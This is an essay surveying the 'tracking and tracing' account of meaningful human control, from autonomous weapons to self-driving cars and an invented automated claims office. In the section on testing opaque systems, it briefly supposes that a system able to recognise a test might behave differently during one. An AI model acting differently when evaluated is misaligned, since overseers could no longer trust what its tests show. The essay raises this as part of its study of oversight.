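# The tracking and tracing conditions of meaningful human control, applied beyond weapons

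## Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

Meaningful human control is control that keeps humans morally responsible for what a system does. The phrase comes from diplomatic arguments over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned it into a pair of conditions, tracking and tracing, which they hoped would also apply to self-driving cars and other civilian machines. The conditions specify what makes an action still a human's when a machine acts without a human deciding each step. This question hardly arose with older tools such as the axe, because the person swinging it decides on the blow.

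### The principle and the complaint against it

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, in which Article 36, a British campaign group, examined its own government's policy on armed drones. A minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and waits for a human to authorise an attack. It added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the controlling system could properly assess the rules of war. A promise of human control alone excludes very little because, as Article 36 replied, even a fully autonomous weapon would have some human setting the parameters of its mission.

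So the group asked for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack. At a minimum, the people planning and launching an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Three years later, Article 36 (2016) traced the demand to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a human who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in a substantive sense, so "meaningful" refers to whatever is needed beyond pressing the button.

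*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found the idea of meaningful human control appealing but imprecise. People had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so some meant control over the weapon and others meant control over certain of its functions. They also disagreed about what control required. Some thought an operator had to make every critical decision, while others thought sound design and predictable behaviour could be enough. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) feared that the phrase might become "an empty platitude" that would look like a solution and postpone the argument.

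Horowitz and Scharre also showed why a stricter definition is hard to write. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, had proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and some means of calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that a thrown rock cannot be called back, and that armies have fired without a complete view of the target at least since the catapult. Almost no weapon in history could meet the proposed standard, so it does little to identify what is new in autonomous weapons.

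Article 36 responded to the charge of vagueness by arguing that replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open, because the adjective only marks what states have to negotiate. That is a fair answer from a group that wants a treaty. Article 36 (2024) still sought one, calling for a ban on systems that target people directly, along with other prohibitions and duties to secure meaningful human control. The answer is much less useful to engineers, who need to know what the term requires before they can design for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to address this problem, arguing that without a detailed theory of meaningful human control, neither lawmakers nor designers can tell which rules or design guidelines follow from it.

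All sides did agree about one case, in which a person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre use this example, and Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) uses nearly the same one. The person is "in the loop", meaning that the system needs a human action before it can proceed. Yet the person doesn't know where the weapon is pointing or whether there is any reason to hold off, and so controls nothing of importance. A fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see performs much the same physical action. Sensors and computers supply everything the pilot knows about the target, and a computer steers the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the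 situation to judge whether the shot is lawful.

Control does not depend simply on having a human present at the instant of firing. Some artillery shells already search a patch of ground for the heat of an engine and strike the first object that fits the target profile. The commander chooses the patch and the moment of launch, but after that has no say over what the shell hits. Article 36 points out that a tractor or a school bus could fit the profile. But it also accepts that if the area is small and the time short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there and can apply the law on that basis.

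### The responsibility gap

An older worry about blame lay behind the campaign. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004) and explained it through the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The operator learns what a device will do from its manual, written or merely understood, and with that knowledge takes over control from the maker. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is therefore rightly held responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

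Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules in use. Matthias imagines a set of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lifts had altered their own parameters since they were installed. Better engineering cannot remove such errors altogether, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias argues that in a growing class of cases, no human has enough control over the machine to take on responsibility for what it does.

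One might object that somebody chose to install the lifts. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling them without proper warning, but treats that as a separate point. This seems to dismiss the objection too quickly. A building owner who has read the warning and installs the lifts anyway has accepted a known risk, and it is not obvious why nobody should be responsible for the consequences.

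In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft did not malfunction, and its orders were clear. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks who could be tried for the crime. The programmers may have disclosed that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case a machine that learns from experience will make choices they neither foresaw nor encouraged. Sparrow therefore compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

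Sparrow argues that the commanding officer isn't responsible either if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths. Sparrow grants that the same would hold for autonomous weapons if "autonomous" meant only "somewhat unpredictable", but armies want these weapons because they can choose targets well. He also doubts that the machine itself can be responsible, since he ties responsibility to punishment and punishment to suffering, and doubts that machines will ever suffer in the way required. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commander's control but not enough to be held responsible for what they do. Since a just war requires that someone can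 be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow's argument depends largely on the premise that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That is doubtful as a general claim. An officer who orders a massacre shares the guilt of the soldiers who carry it out, even though they act freely. Sparrow's officer, however, gave no such order. Sparrow regards the autonomous weapons of 2007 as comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray, and he does not say that a responsibility gap already exists. His argument gains force only as machines make more of the choices.

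Armies could require a human to approve every strike. Sparrow thinks this would work for a while, until the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links pushed the human out. Even with human approval, blame could be hard to assign. He describes a pilot who has the final say but relies on a display that uses artificial intelligence to label nearby aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. This makes Horowitz and Scharre's example somewhat less reassuring, because the pilot's judgement depends on the accuracy of the information the pilot receives.

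The other proposed solution is to declare by law that the commander is responsible, whatever happens. Sparrow objects that this would punish officers for things they could not control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a practical objection. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a court may be unable to enforce the declaration if the commander had none of these. In their view, control has to exist before anyone is blamed. They drew their account of that control from the philosophy of free will.

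### From free will to machines

Philosophers have long asked how anyone can be responsible for an action if genes, upbringing and circumstances explain it. Incompatibilists say that nobody can. Some of them, the libertarians, infer that humans must have a special power to escape such causes, while free will sceptics infer that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists hold that a person can be responsible for an action that has a causal explanation. Hobbes and Hume required only that the action flow from the agent's own desires and not from outside force. The actions of a severely disordered person may also flow from that person's desires, so present-day compatibilists add a capacity to control one's actions rationally. Handing a decision to a machine might end responsibility at once if responsibility needed a power that only humans possess. The compatibilist view requires only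 rational control of an ordinary, causal sort, so one can ask whether that control survives the handover.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from a compatibilist theory of responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They defend it only as a promising place to start, not as the right theory. Its central notion is guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that produced it, meaning the decision-making process behind it, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

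Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act on them in a sufficient range of circumstances. Suppose an agoraphobic sees somebody in the street who needs rescue. Going out would carry no serious risk, and the agoraphobic agrees that it would be right to go, but the phobia makes it extremely difficult to leave the house, and they stay inside. Judging such a case requires asking how the mechanism behind the person's behaviour would operate in different circumstances. The person need not have been able to bring those circumstances about, because responsiveness is a disposition of the mechanism, just as a glass is fragile whether or not anyone drops it.

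A mechanism is a person's own when they have taken responsibility for it. To do this, they must recognize, on suitable evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally as a result. This is less demanding than it may seem. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random way of deciding, and cannot blame the coin afterwards. A victim of brainwashing may weigh considerations fluently and change course when the considerations change, so the mechanism responds well to reasons, but it isn't the victim's own because the reasons are somebody else's. This differs from the case of the agoraphobic, whose mechanism isn't responsive enough to reasons.

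Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of mechanisms inside one human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the theory usable for machines by letting the mechanism behind an action include devices and other people. They draw on the view, from cognitive science and philosophy, that the mind itself extends into the body and its surroundings. Their step seems to need only the weaker claim that a human can act through a process with parts outside the head, as a commander acts through a staff, a set of targeting rules and a drone. Machines, people, rules and institutions, taken together as the thing that acts, form a socio-technical system. We can ask whether such a system would act differently if there were good reason to, just as we ask this of the agoraphobic.

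In the ordinary case, the person who has the reasons also owns the mechanism that responds to them. In a weapons programme, the reasons may belong to a legislator, the technical understanding to an engineer, and the order to an officer who has met neither. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore loosen both parts of the theory when they apply it to such cases.

Responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and requires that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human moral reasons, or the facts that bear on them, changed. Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A system that fails the tracking condition resembles the agoraphobic, because humans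 start it but their reasons do not guide its behaviour. A system that fails only the tracing condition resembles the victim of brainwashing, however intelligently it behaves.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer tracking and tracing as necessary conditions of meaningful human control, so a system that fails either one is not under such control. They do not claim that meeting both guarantees good conduct. In their own example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to. She also understands what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon meets both conditions and that the commander is culpable for the attack.

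## What it means for a system to track human reasons

A system can do what a human reason recommends without responding to that reason. The tracking condition therefore needs a test that distinguishes responding to a reason from merely acting in line with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their test from the theory of knowledge, where philosophers had faced the similar problem of distinguishing people who know something from people who happen to be right.

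### Nozick's four conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven update a stock example to show what is wrong with the traditional account of knowledge as true, justified belief. Someone watching a Wimbledon final goes to the kitchen for coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. On returning, they see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumed and Federer won. The viewer's belief is true and well grounded, but we would not call it knowledge.

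In *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick (1981) pointed out that intermediate links connect a fact to our belief in it, and that these links can sometimes produce the belief when the fact is missing from the other end. Here the television picture is such a link. Nozick's remedy was to ask what the person would have believed if things had been different. On his account, a person S knows a proposition P when four conditions hold:

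1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The viewer fails condition 3, which philosophers call sensitivity. If Federer had lost the resumed match, the viewer would still believe he had won. A smoke alarm that goes off in this fire but would have stayed silent in most fires like it lacks the equivalent of condition 4, which is called adherence.

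Sensitivity and adherence are both subjunctive conditionals, which are claims about what would happen if something were the case. The "if" of elementary logic is too weak here because it makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Since Federer did win, "if Federer lost, the viewer does not believe he won" would automatically be true. A subjunctive conditional concerns situations that differ from the actual one, which philosophers call possible worlds. As Barrington (2020) explains in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, sensitivity concerns the closest worlds in which P is false, and adherence concerns nearby worlds in which P is true. The closest world in which Federer loses is one where he plays slightly worse after the rain. A world in which nobody invented tennis is much further away.

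Nozick had to qualify his tracking account by holding fixed the method a person uses to form a belief. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* illustrates why with a grandmother whose grandson visits her looking well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well either way. Yet she seems to know that he is well. Holding her method fixed allows for this, because she formed her belief by looking at him, and looking would not have led her to believe he was well if he were ill and looked it.

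### From beliefs to actions

Because the account includes the method by which a person forms a belief, it can cover beliefs formed with a machine. Suppose a military officer checks for children at a target using a system that would report them if they were present and would not if they were absent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a requirement they call dual tracking. The beliefs that a human forms through the system must follow the facts, as they do in this example. The system's behaviour must also follow the human's moral reasons, so that the system would act differently if those reasons changed in a morally relevant way.

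A system can satisfy either half without the other. One drone might give its commander a perfect picture of the target but attack despite an order to hold fire. Another might obey every order but mistake a school for a barracks.

Their illustration of the second half is slightly confusing. To show what it would mean for the human's reasons to be different, they imagine that the people at the target are young men carrying explosives instead of children, but this changes the facts. A clearer example would change only the reason. If the same children were in the same school and the commander received a new rule forbidding attacks within 500 metres of any school, a system that tracks the commander's reasons would now hold fire.

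A system can also fail to track a human reason because it gets the facts wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a story from the Falklands War in which a British naval defence system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because France, an ally, used Exocets. Argentina had fired this one. The commanders wanted to stop enemy missiles, but the system sorted missiles by type. The story may not be historically accurate, but it shows how a system could fail to track its commanders' reason even though nobody had programmed it to disregard that reason.

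Tracking also depends on what the human knows. In another of their examples, a cockpit gauge always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. It still tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for a new crew that doesn't. The system itself doesn't need a general capacity for moral understanding, as long as its behaviour changes when it should.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

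A system can produce good results without tracking human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an example from the machine-learning researchers Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in which a program learns from labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies. In their retelling, it then sorts new photographs without a mistake. But the program was relying on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures and not in the husky pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

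To track wolves, the program would have to label this wolf correctly and also get wolves and non-wolves right in "a great variety of possible worlds", some with snow and some with green vegetation. This condition is stricter than Nozick's, which covers only the closest worlds, and the example shows why the stricter condition is needed. Suppose we replace a photograph of a wolf in snow with the next photograph in the collection that shows no wolf, which is of a husky on grass. The program labels it correctly. If we instead keep the snowy scene and replace only the animal, the program fails. Both changes are small, and it isn't obvious which one leads to the "closest" world without a wolf. People who deploy a system cannot choose which kind of change it will meet, so they need it to handle both.

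### A claims office

An invented example shows how much a system's accuracy can differ from its tracking of human reasons. An office uses an automated system to decide 10,000 claims for a benefit. Of these, 200 lack a required form, and the system refuses all 200, as the rules require. The ministry then rules that a hospital stay excuses a missing form, and 40 of the 200 claimants had such a stay. When the office runs the claims again, the system pays 10 of those 40 and wrongly pays 20 of the other 160. It decides the 9,800 complete claims correctly.

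| Claims without the form | Paid | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant was in hospital | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Claimant was not in hospital | 20 | 140 | 160 |

The system has made 50 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, an accuracy of 99.5%, but it responded to the new reason in only 10 of the 40 cases where that reason applies, or 25%. If it had kept refusing all 200 claims as though the ministry had never ruled, it would have made 40 mistakes and scored 99.6%, so an office judging by overall accuracy should prefer a system on which the ruling has no effect.

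The two conditionals give more useful measures. Applied to actions, adherence becomes "if a hospital stay excused this claimant, the system would pay". The 40 hospital cases are the evidence for it, and the system fails in 30 of them, an error rate of 75%. Sensitivity becomes "if no hospital stay excused this claimant, the system would not pay". The evidence for that is the other 160 cases, where the error rate is 20 in 160, or 12.5%. (Statisticians use "sensitivity" for the share of genuine cases that a test catches. That corresponds to Nozick's adherence, so the word can mislead.)

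Neither rate is enough on its own. A system that paid a random quarter of the 200 would also pay about 10 of the hospital patients, but it would pay about 40 of the others, and a hospital stay would not affect anyone's chance of payment. In the example, a hospital stay raises that chance from 12.5% to 25%, so the system seems to respond to something connected with the ruling, though only weakly.

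Even that may be too generous, because the two rates compare different claimants, whereas the conditionals concern what would happen to the same claimant in different circumstances. The system may have started paying people who send long letters. Hospital patients tend to have more to explain, so it would pay more of them, along with some other people who write at length. It would then be relying on the length of the letter, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. To find out, the office could take a claim that the system paid, replace the hospital letter with an equally long letter about a change of address, and run the claim again.

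The 30 wrong refusals are also ambiguous. The system may have missed the hospital stay in the file, and so failed to follow the facts, or it may have registered the stay and refused anyway, and so failed to follow the ministry's reason. The office needs to know which happened, because better document reading would fix only the first problem.

### How wide a range, and whose threshold?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the relevant reasons "in a sufficient number of occasions" rather than perfectly, and they allow that a system based on probabilities can qualify if it passes a reasonable threshold. The required level depends on the setting. A robot in health care, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. They give no figures, and seven years later Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft, found that the concept still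 lacked sufficiently explicit guidelines for applying it.

The range of cases to consider is as unsettled as the pass mark. Philosophers who reject Nozick's sensitivity often prefer a condition called safety, which requires that in nearby worlds where you hold a belief, the belief is true. The drawback, Alspector-Kelly notes, is that a belief can be safe just because the worlds in which it is false are too distant to count, however poor its basis. A similar standard for machines would pass a claims system that could not recognise an earthquake as an excuse, provided that earthquakes never happened in the area. This might be acceptable for a small benefits office, but much less so for a system that could do great harm in a rare emergency.

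But a sensitivity requirement can be too strict. Alspector-Kelly describes someone who left a drink with ice cubes on the patio for four hours in 95°F heat. They surely know that the ice has melted, but if somebody had moved the glass to the fridge, they would still believe it had melted. The artillery shell that cannot distinguish a school bus from its target is similarly insensitive, yet Article 36 was willing to accept its use over a small area and for a short time.

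A workable range of circumstances would cover whatever could happen where and when people let the system operate, including rare events if a mistake in them would be grave. People can then meet the tracking condition by improving the system or by restricting its use, though someone has to enforce the restriction. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a vehicle that cannot interact safely with cyclists and pedestrians may remain under meaningful human control if it has separate lanes.

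A system can decide correctly in most cases and still fail to track human reasons. Someone who holds one lottery ticket among millions will almost certainly lose, but most philosophers agree that the person doesn't *know* this before the draw. Their evidence concerns only the odds, not their particular ticket. A claims office that refused every incomplete claim because valid excuses are rare would be in the same position. It would nearly always be right, but no fact about any particular claimant could have changed its decision.

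So there should be at least two thresholds, one for each conditional. The two kinds of error affect different people, since 30 hospital patients go without money they are owed and the public pays for 20 mistaken awards. The office could achieve perfect adherence by paying all 200 claims, but it would then fail sensitivity in all 160 cases without an excuse. How to balance these errors is a policy decision, and a programmer who picks a cut-off score makes that decision even if nobody asked them to. The body that answers for the consequences has a better claim to make it, preferably before the system starts work.

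The tracking condition depends on norms, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept, and a critic could say that this makes tracking a matter of opinion. But guidance control also depends on norms, since it requires only that a person respond to reasons in a sufficient range of circumstances, and courts and employers regularly apply standards of that kind to people.

### Red barns and the description of a reason

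Saul Kripke raised a well-known objection to Nozick in a talk in the 1980s. Adams and Clarke's *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke* discusses a version in which Peg is looking at a real red barn. Fake barns exist, but nobody can fake a red one. If there were no red barn in front of her, Peg would not believe there was, so she can know that it is a red barn. But if there were no barn at all, she might be looking at a white fake and mistake it for a barn. Nozick's conditions therefore seem to imply that Peg knows there is a red barn but doesn't know there is a barn, which is absurd.

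We can build the same case in the claims office. Suppose hospitals send their records directly to the office, so nobody can fake a stay. The ministry has also excused people whose homes flooded, but the system accepts any letter that mentions a flood. It records the accepted excuse next to each payment. A woman who was in hospital receives her money. If she had not been in hospital, the system would not have excused her as a patient, so it tracks hospital stays. But without a valid excuse, she might have sent a false flood letter, as some claimants do, and the system would have excused her anyway. It therefore fails to track valid excuses, even though every hospital stay is one. The result depends on how broadly the reason is described, so a supplier could use the narrow description to pass a system that a critic could fail using the broad one.

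Adams and Clarke defend Nozick by appealing to the method by which a belief is formed. Peg relies on the look of a *red* barn, and that look supports both of her beliefs. If there had been only a white fake, she would not have been using that method. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* applies a related test to the reasons for a belief, and requires that they would not obtain if the belief were untrue. On either approach, the woman's payment passes under both descriptions, because it rested on a hospital record that would not have existed unless she had a valid excuse. The flood letters are a different method, which is tested separately and fails.

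One objection is that anyone can defend any system by defining its methods narrowly enough. Adams and Clarke anticipate this and reply that narrow methods exist in nature, since a stickleback has to detect the red spot on its rivals. This is true, but it doesn't help decide where one method stops and another starts. Kaminash reports in *When Sensitivity Conflicts with Closure* that Nozick himself said his account still needed rules for characterising methods. Separate pieces of code might handle hospital records and flood letters, but a neural network may have no such boundary between methods.

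Control allows a better reply. Kripke's example is embarrassing because anyone who knows that a thing is a red barn can work out that it is a barn. Nobody expects a claims system to make the equivalent inference. It can handle hospital stays properly and other excuses badly, and reporting this involves no paradox. Control also concerns all the routes by which a system reaches decisions, so a supplier cannot set the flood letters aside by pointing to one woman's payment.

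The verdict still depends on the description, but the people who hold the reason can say which description they meant. If the ministry wanted to excuse hospital patients, the narrow test is right for that ruling. If it wanted nobody to lose money through events beyond their control, a system that responds only to hospital records does not track that reason.

Kripke criticises Nozick's account of knowledge, and Barrington offers thirteen further counterexamples. Most of this dispute does not affect the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not need Nozick to be right about knowledge. They use his conditionals to state a necessary condition for control. To refute it, a critic would need an example of a system that humans meaningfully control even though its behaviour would stay the same if their reasons changed.

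### Showing that an opaque system tracks

The 2018 definition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human moral reasons, which goes beyond Nozick's account of tracking. In another of Kripke's examples, a scientist named Steve finds that a drug cures a disease but forgets to run a placebo control. The placebo would have failed, so Adams and Clarke argue that Steve's belief tracks the fact and he does know that the drug works, although he lacks confirmation. By the same reasoning, a claims system might track the ministry's reasons before anyone has checked. It is debatable whether checking belongs in the tracking condition, but it seems right to require it somewhere, because an official who has no idea whether the system would follow the next ruling cannot rely on it to do so, even if it would.

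Many machine-learning systems are opaque, meaning that even their developers cannot tell from the inner workings why the system produced a given output. But the conditionals are about behaviour, which an office can test from the outside. It can remove the hospital stay from the 40 files that include one, add a stay to the other 160, and run them all again. In one respect this is easier than testing a person, since nobody can put a caseworker back in the same conditions with only one fact changed.

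The number of tests limits what they can establish. At the usual 95% confidence level, 10 payments in 40 cases are consistent with a true response rate anywhere from about 14% to 40%. If a system passes all 300 of 300 independent tests, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of cases of the kind tested.

Most of the difficulty lies in that qualification. Nobody would think to try a husky in the snow unless they already suspected that the snow mattered. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models do well on ready-made moral puzzles but struggle to pick out the morally relevant features of a noisy situation. An office that tests its system on tidy files may therefore overestimate how well it works. A learning system like Matthias's lifts can also change after it has passed, and a system that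 can recognise a test might behave differently in one.

We trust doctors and caseworkers on the basis of more than their conduct, even though human minds are opaque too. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, and that professional training gives them both a shared background. Neither is reliably available with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps with little supervision. We can therefore infer more about the next unusual case from a few good decisions by a trained caseworker than from the same decisions by a machine.

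Baum and colleagues also want people to be able to state their reasons to the system in a form that keeps the structure of those reasons, including their exceptions and relative weights. They reject a mechanism that hides the considerations behind a rule in an opaque optimisation target, even if it gets every individual case right. This demand is reasonable, but it is separate from tracking, and they present it that way. A system that would respond correctly across the whole relevant range tracks human reasons, however obscure its workings. But opacity leaves people with less reason to expect good behaviour outside the tests. A handful of trials may be enough if the office can inspect the hospital rule and see that it uses the right entry in the file. Otherwise, the office has to confine the system to the conditions it has tested, and test again whenever the rules or the software change.

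Baum and colleagues conclude that where current technology cannot meet their demands, people should postpone deploying high-risk systems and leave the standard as it is. The claims office could take a milder course by leaving the 9,800 complete claims with the system and giving the 200 incomplete ones to caseworkers until the system passed tests of both conditionals.

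## Whose reasons, and which ones, the system must track

The claims office could test its system because it knew that the reason to test for was the ministry's. The 2018 definition requires the reasons to be human but doesn't say whose they must be. A system that doesn't track its operator's reasons can still be under meaningful human control, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else along the chain, such as a designer, a programmer or a legislator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding which reasons are "relevant" is a normative decision. Two people could therefore agree on the definition and on every fact about a system, and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

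For self-driving cars, they give a partial answer. The car should obey all the traffic rules that a public authority sets and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of those conventions. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the authority's reasons should take priority over the driver's, or whose should prevail when a minister and a judge disagree.

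### From the steering wheel to the statute book

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to order the candidates. They started from a model in traffic psychology that divides driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic, and operating the wheel and pedals. On that model, a person who only sets the destination still counts as controlling the car, even without understanding how it gets there. Software that operates the wheel also counts as a controller, although nobody can hold it responsible for a crash. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted a more demanding idea of control, so they turned to the philosophy of action.

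Philosophers of action had noticed that one movement can have many correct explanations, each explaining the one before. A car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway. She wants to leave because she is going home, and she is going home because she wants an early night, which will help her do well at work.

The proximity scale arranges reasons like these by how closely they influence what the system does. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer right or to brake, are at the near end. Plans, such as driving home, are further away, and norms and values are at the far end. Proximal reasons usually come closer in time to the behaviour, and they are simpler. Unlike the intention to brake, the plan to drive home breaks down into turns and changes of speed. Distal (more distant) reasons affect the system only through more proximal ones. The scale is continuous, and only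 the order of the reasons matters. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater waits about 14 minutes for it to respond, but the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason.

People often have a distal reason without any proximal ones. A train passenger plans to reach a certain city by noon and has no intentions about the speed or the track. So a person can give up the wheel without giving up control, and having the wheel may not be enough for control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on "autopilot" when a lorry crossed the road. The car would have slowed if the driver had braked, so it was responsive to his proximal reasons. But he also meant to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that reason. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it could not detect that he wasn't going to step in, so it didn't slow down and stop in the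 emergency lane. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control if it makes the system respond to reasons it would otherwise miss. That seems right, and it undermines the common assumption that humans lose a little control with every task they hand over.

### The state as a holder of reasons

Different agents typically hold the reasons at different points on the scale. Drivers and other users hold the proximal ones, while a government expresses its reasons through laws that constrain everyone's plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio infer that several agents can control a system at once, including "supraindividual agents, such as a company, a given society or a state".

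In *Automated Vehicles*, Calvert, Johnsen and George describe how a society's reasons can shape a machine's behaviour without legislators being present. Suppose a car's sensors work badly in dim light. People have a reason not to harm others, so the designers specify that the car may drive itself only in sufficient daylight, and the law prohibits using it outside that limit.

A state is nevertheless an odd holder of reasons. Legislators vote for the same statute from different motives, sometimes in return for a favour, and a statute can remain in force after everyone who voted for it has died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention the large philosophical literature on shared intentions but leave it aside. They may not need it, since we could say that a system tracks the state's reasons if its behaviour would change whenever the law changed by the recognised procedure. This makes the state a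 controller in a thin sense, which doesn't require anything like a driver's state of mind. Tracking the state's reasons would still not be enough for meaningful human control, because the tracing condition requires an individual human who understands the system.

When reasons conflict, designers need a rule for choosing between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a sample rule, under which the system ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distal one and responds to the most proximal of the rest.

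They illustrate the rule with two drivers on the same foggy night. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives herself until the car detects a wreck in her lane and swerves around it. The car overrides her because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John is using the autopilot when he reaches the wreck. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and pushes the accelerator. The car disables the pedals and the wheel, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest. The legal duty to rescue prevails because it is more distal than John's plan to go home.

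The rule obscures the fact that Lucy's car overrides her for the sake of something she wants herself, while John's car overrides him for the sake of other people. Most drivers would accept the first much more readily. If John's car is under human control, it is mainly under the control of the people who made the rescue law.

The rule also ranks reasons by their distance from the action rather than by their authority. Calvert and colleagues describe an automated vehicle stuck behind double-parked cars because it won't cross a solid line. A traffic management centre can give it permission to cross, with due regard for safety. The ban on crossing solid lines is a general norm and the permission concerns one car at one moment, so the sample rule would seem to leave the car where it is. A defender could reply that the permission serves a still more distal reason, such as keeping traffic moving.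 But if some broader purpose can justify every exception, the rule resolves few conflicts.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other rules might give more weight to users' freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a given system should track. The proximity scale sorts these reasons, but people still have to choose among them.

### The unlawful commander

The choice of whose reasons the system must track, and which ones, matters most when the person in charge has bad reasons, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count her attack as under meaningful human control because the weapon responds to her reasons.

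Yet they also say that current autonomous weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition, because these weapons cannot follow the reasoning the law requires about necessity, proportionality and the difference between civilians and combatants. The same weapon could therefore fail the condition when used by a commander who wants to obey the law and meet it when used by one who doesn't. It seems strange that a person could bring a weapon under control by lowering her standards. But nobody wants the second commander to escape blame by pleading that the weapon was out of control.

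Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. On the standard account, it is a mental state made up of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting, and most philosophers take it to be a fact. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Alida is mistaken about a fact, but people can also know a fact and fail to see that it is a reason.

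This distinction applies along the whole proximity scale. A driver may intend a right turn that leads nowhere, or spend years on a career plan that does her no good, so both proximal and distal motives can differ from what there is reason to do. Veluwenkamp objects that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale consists of intentions, plans and values, which strictly speaking aren't reasons, and that engineers who follow it may build systems that respond to the wrong things.

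He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind it does. A drug addict who cannot resist the next dose wants the high and believes that the drug will provide it, so her behaviour follows her motivating reasons perfectly. But she cannot act on the good reasons she has for stopping. If following one's motives were enough for control, the addict would be in control, and the theory would no longer distinguish her from anyone else. The account of meaningful human control owes much of its plausibility to that theory, so "reason" should mean the same thing in both.

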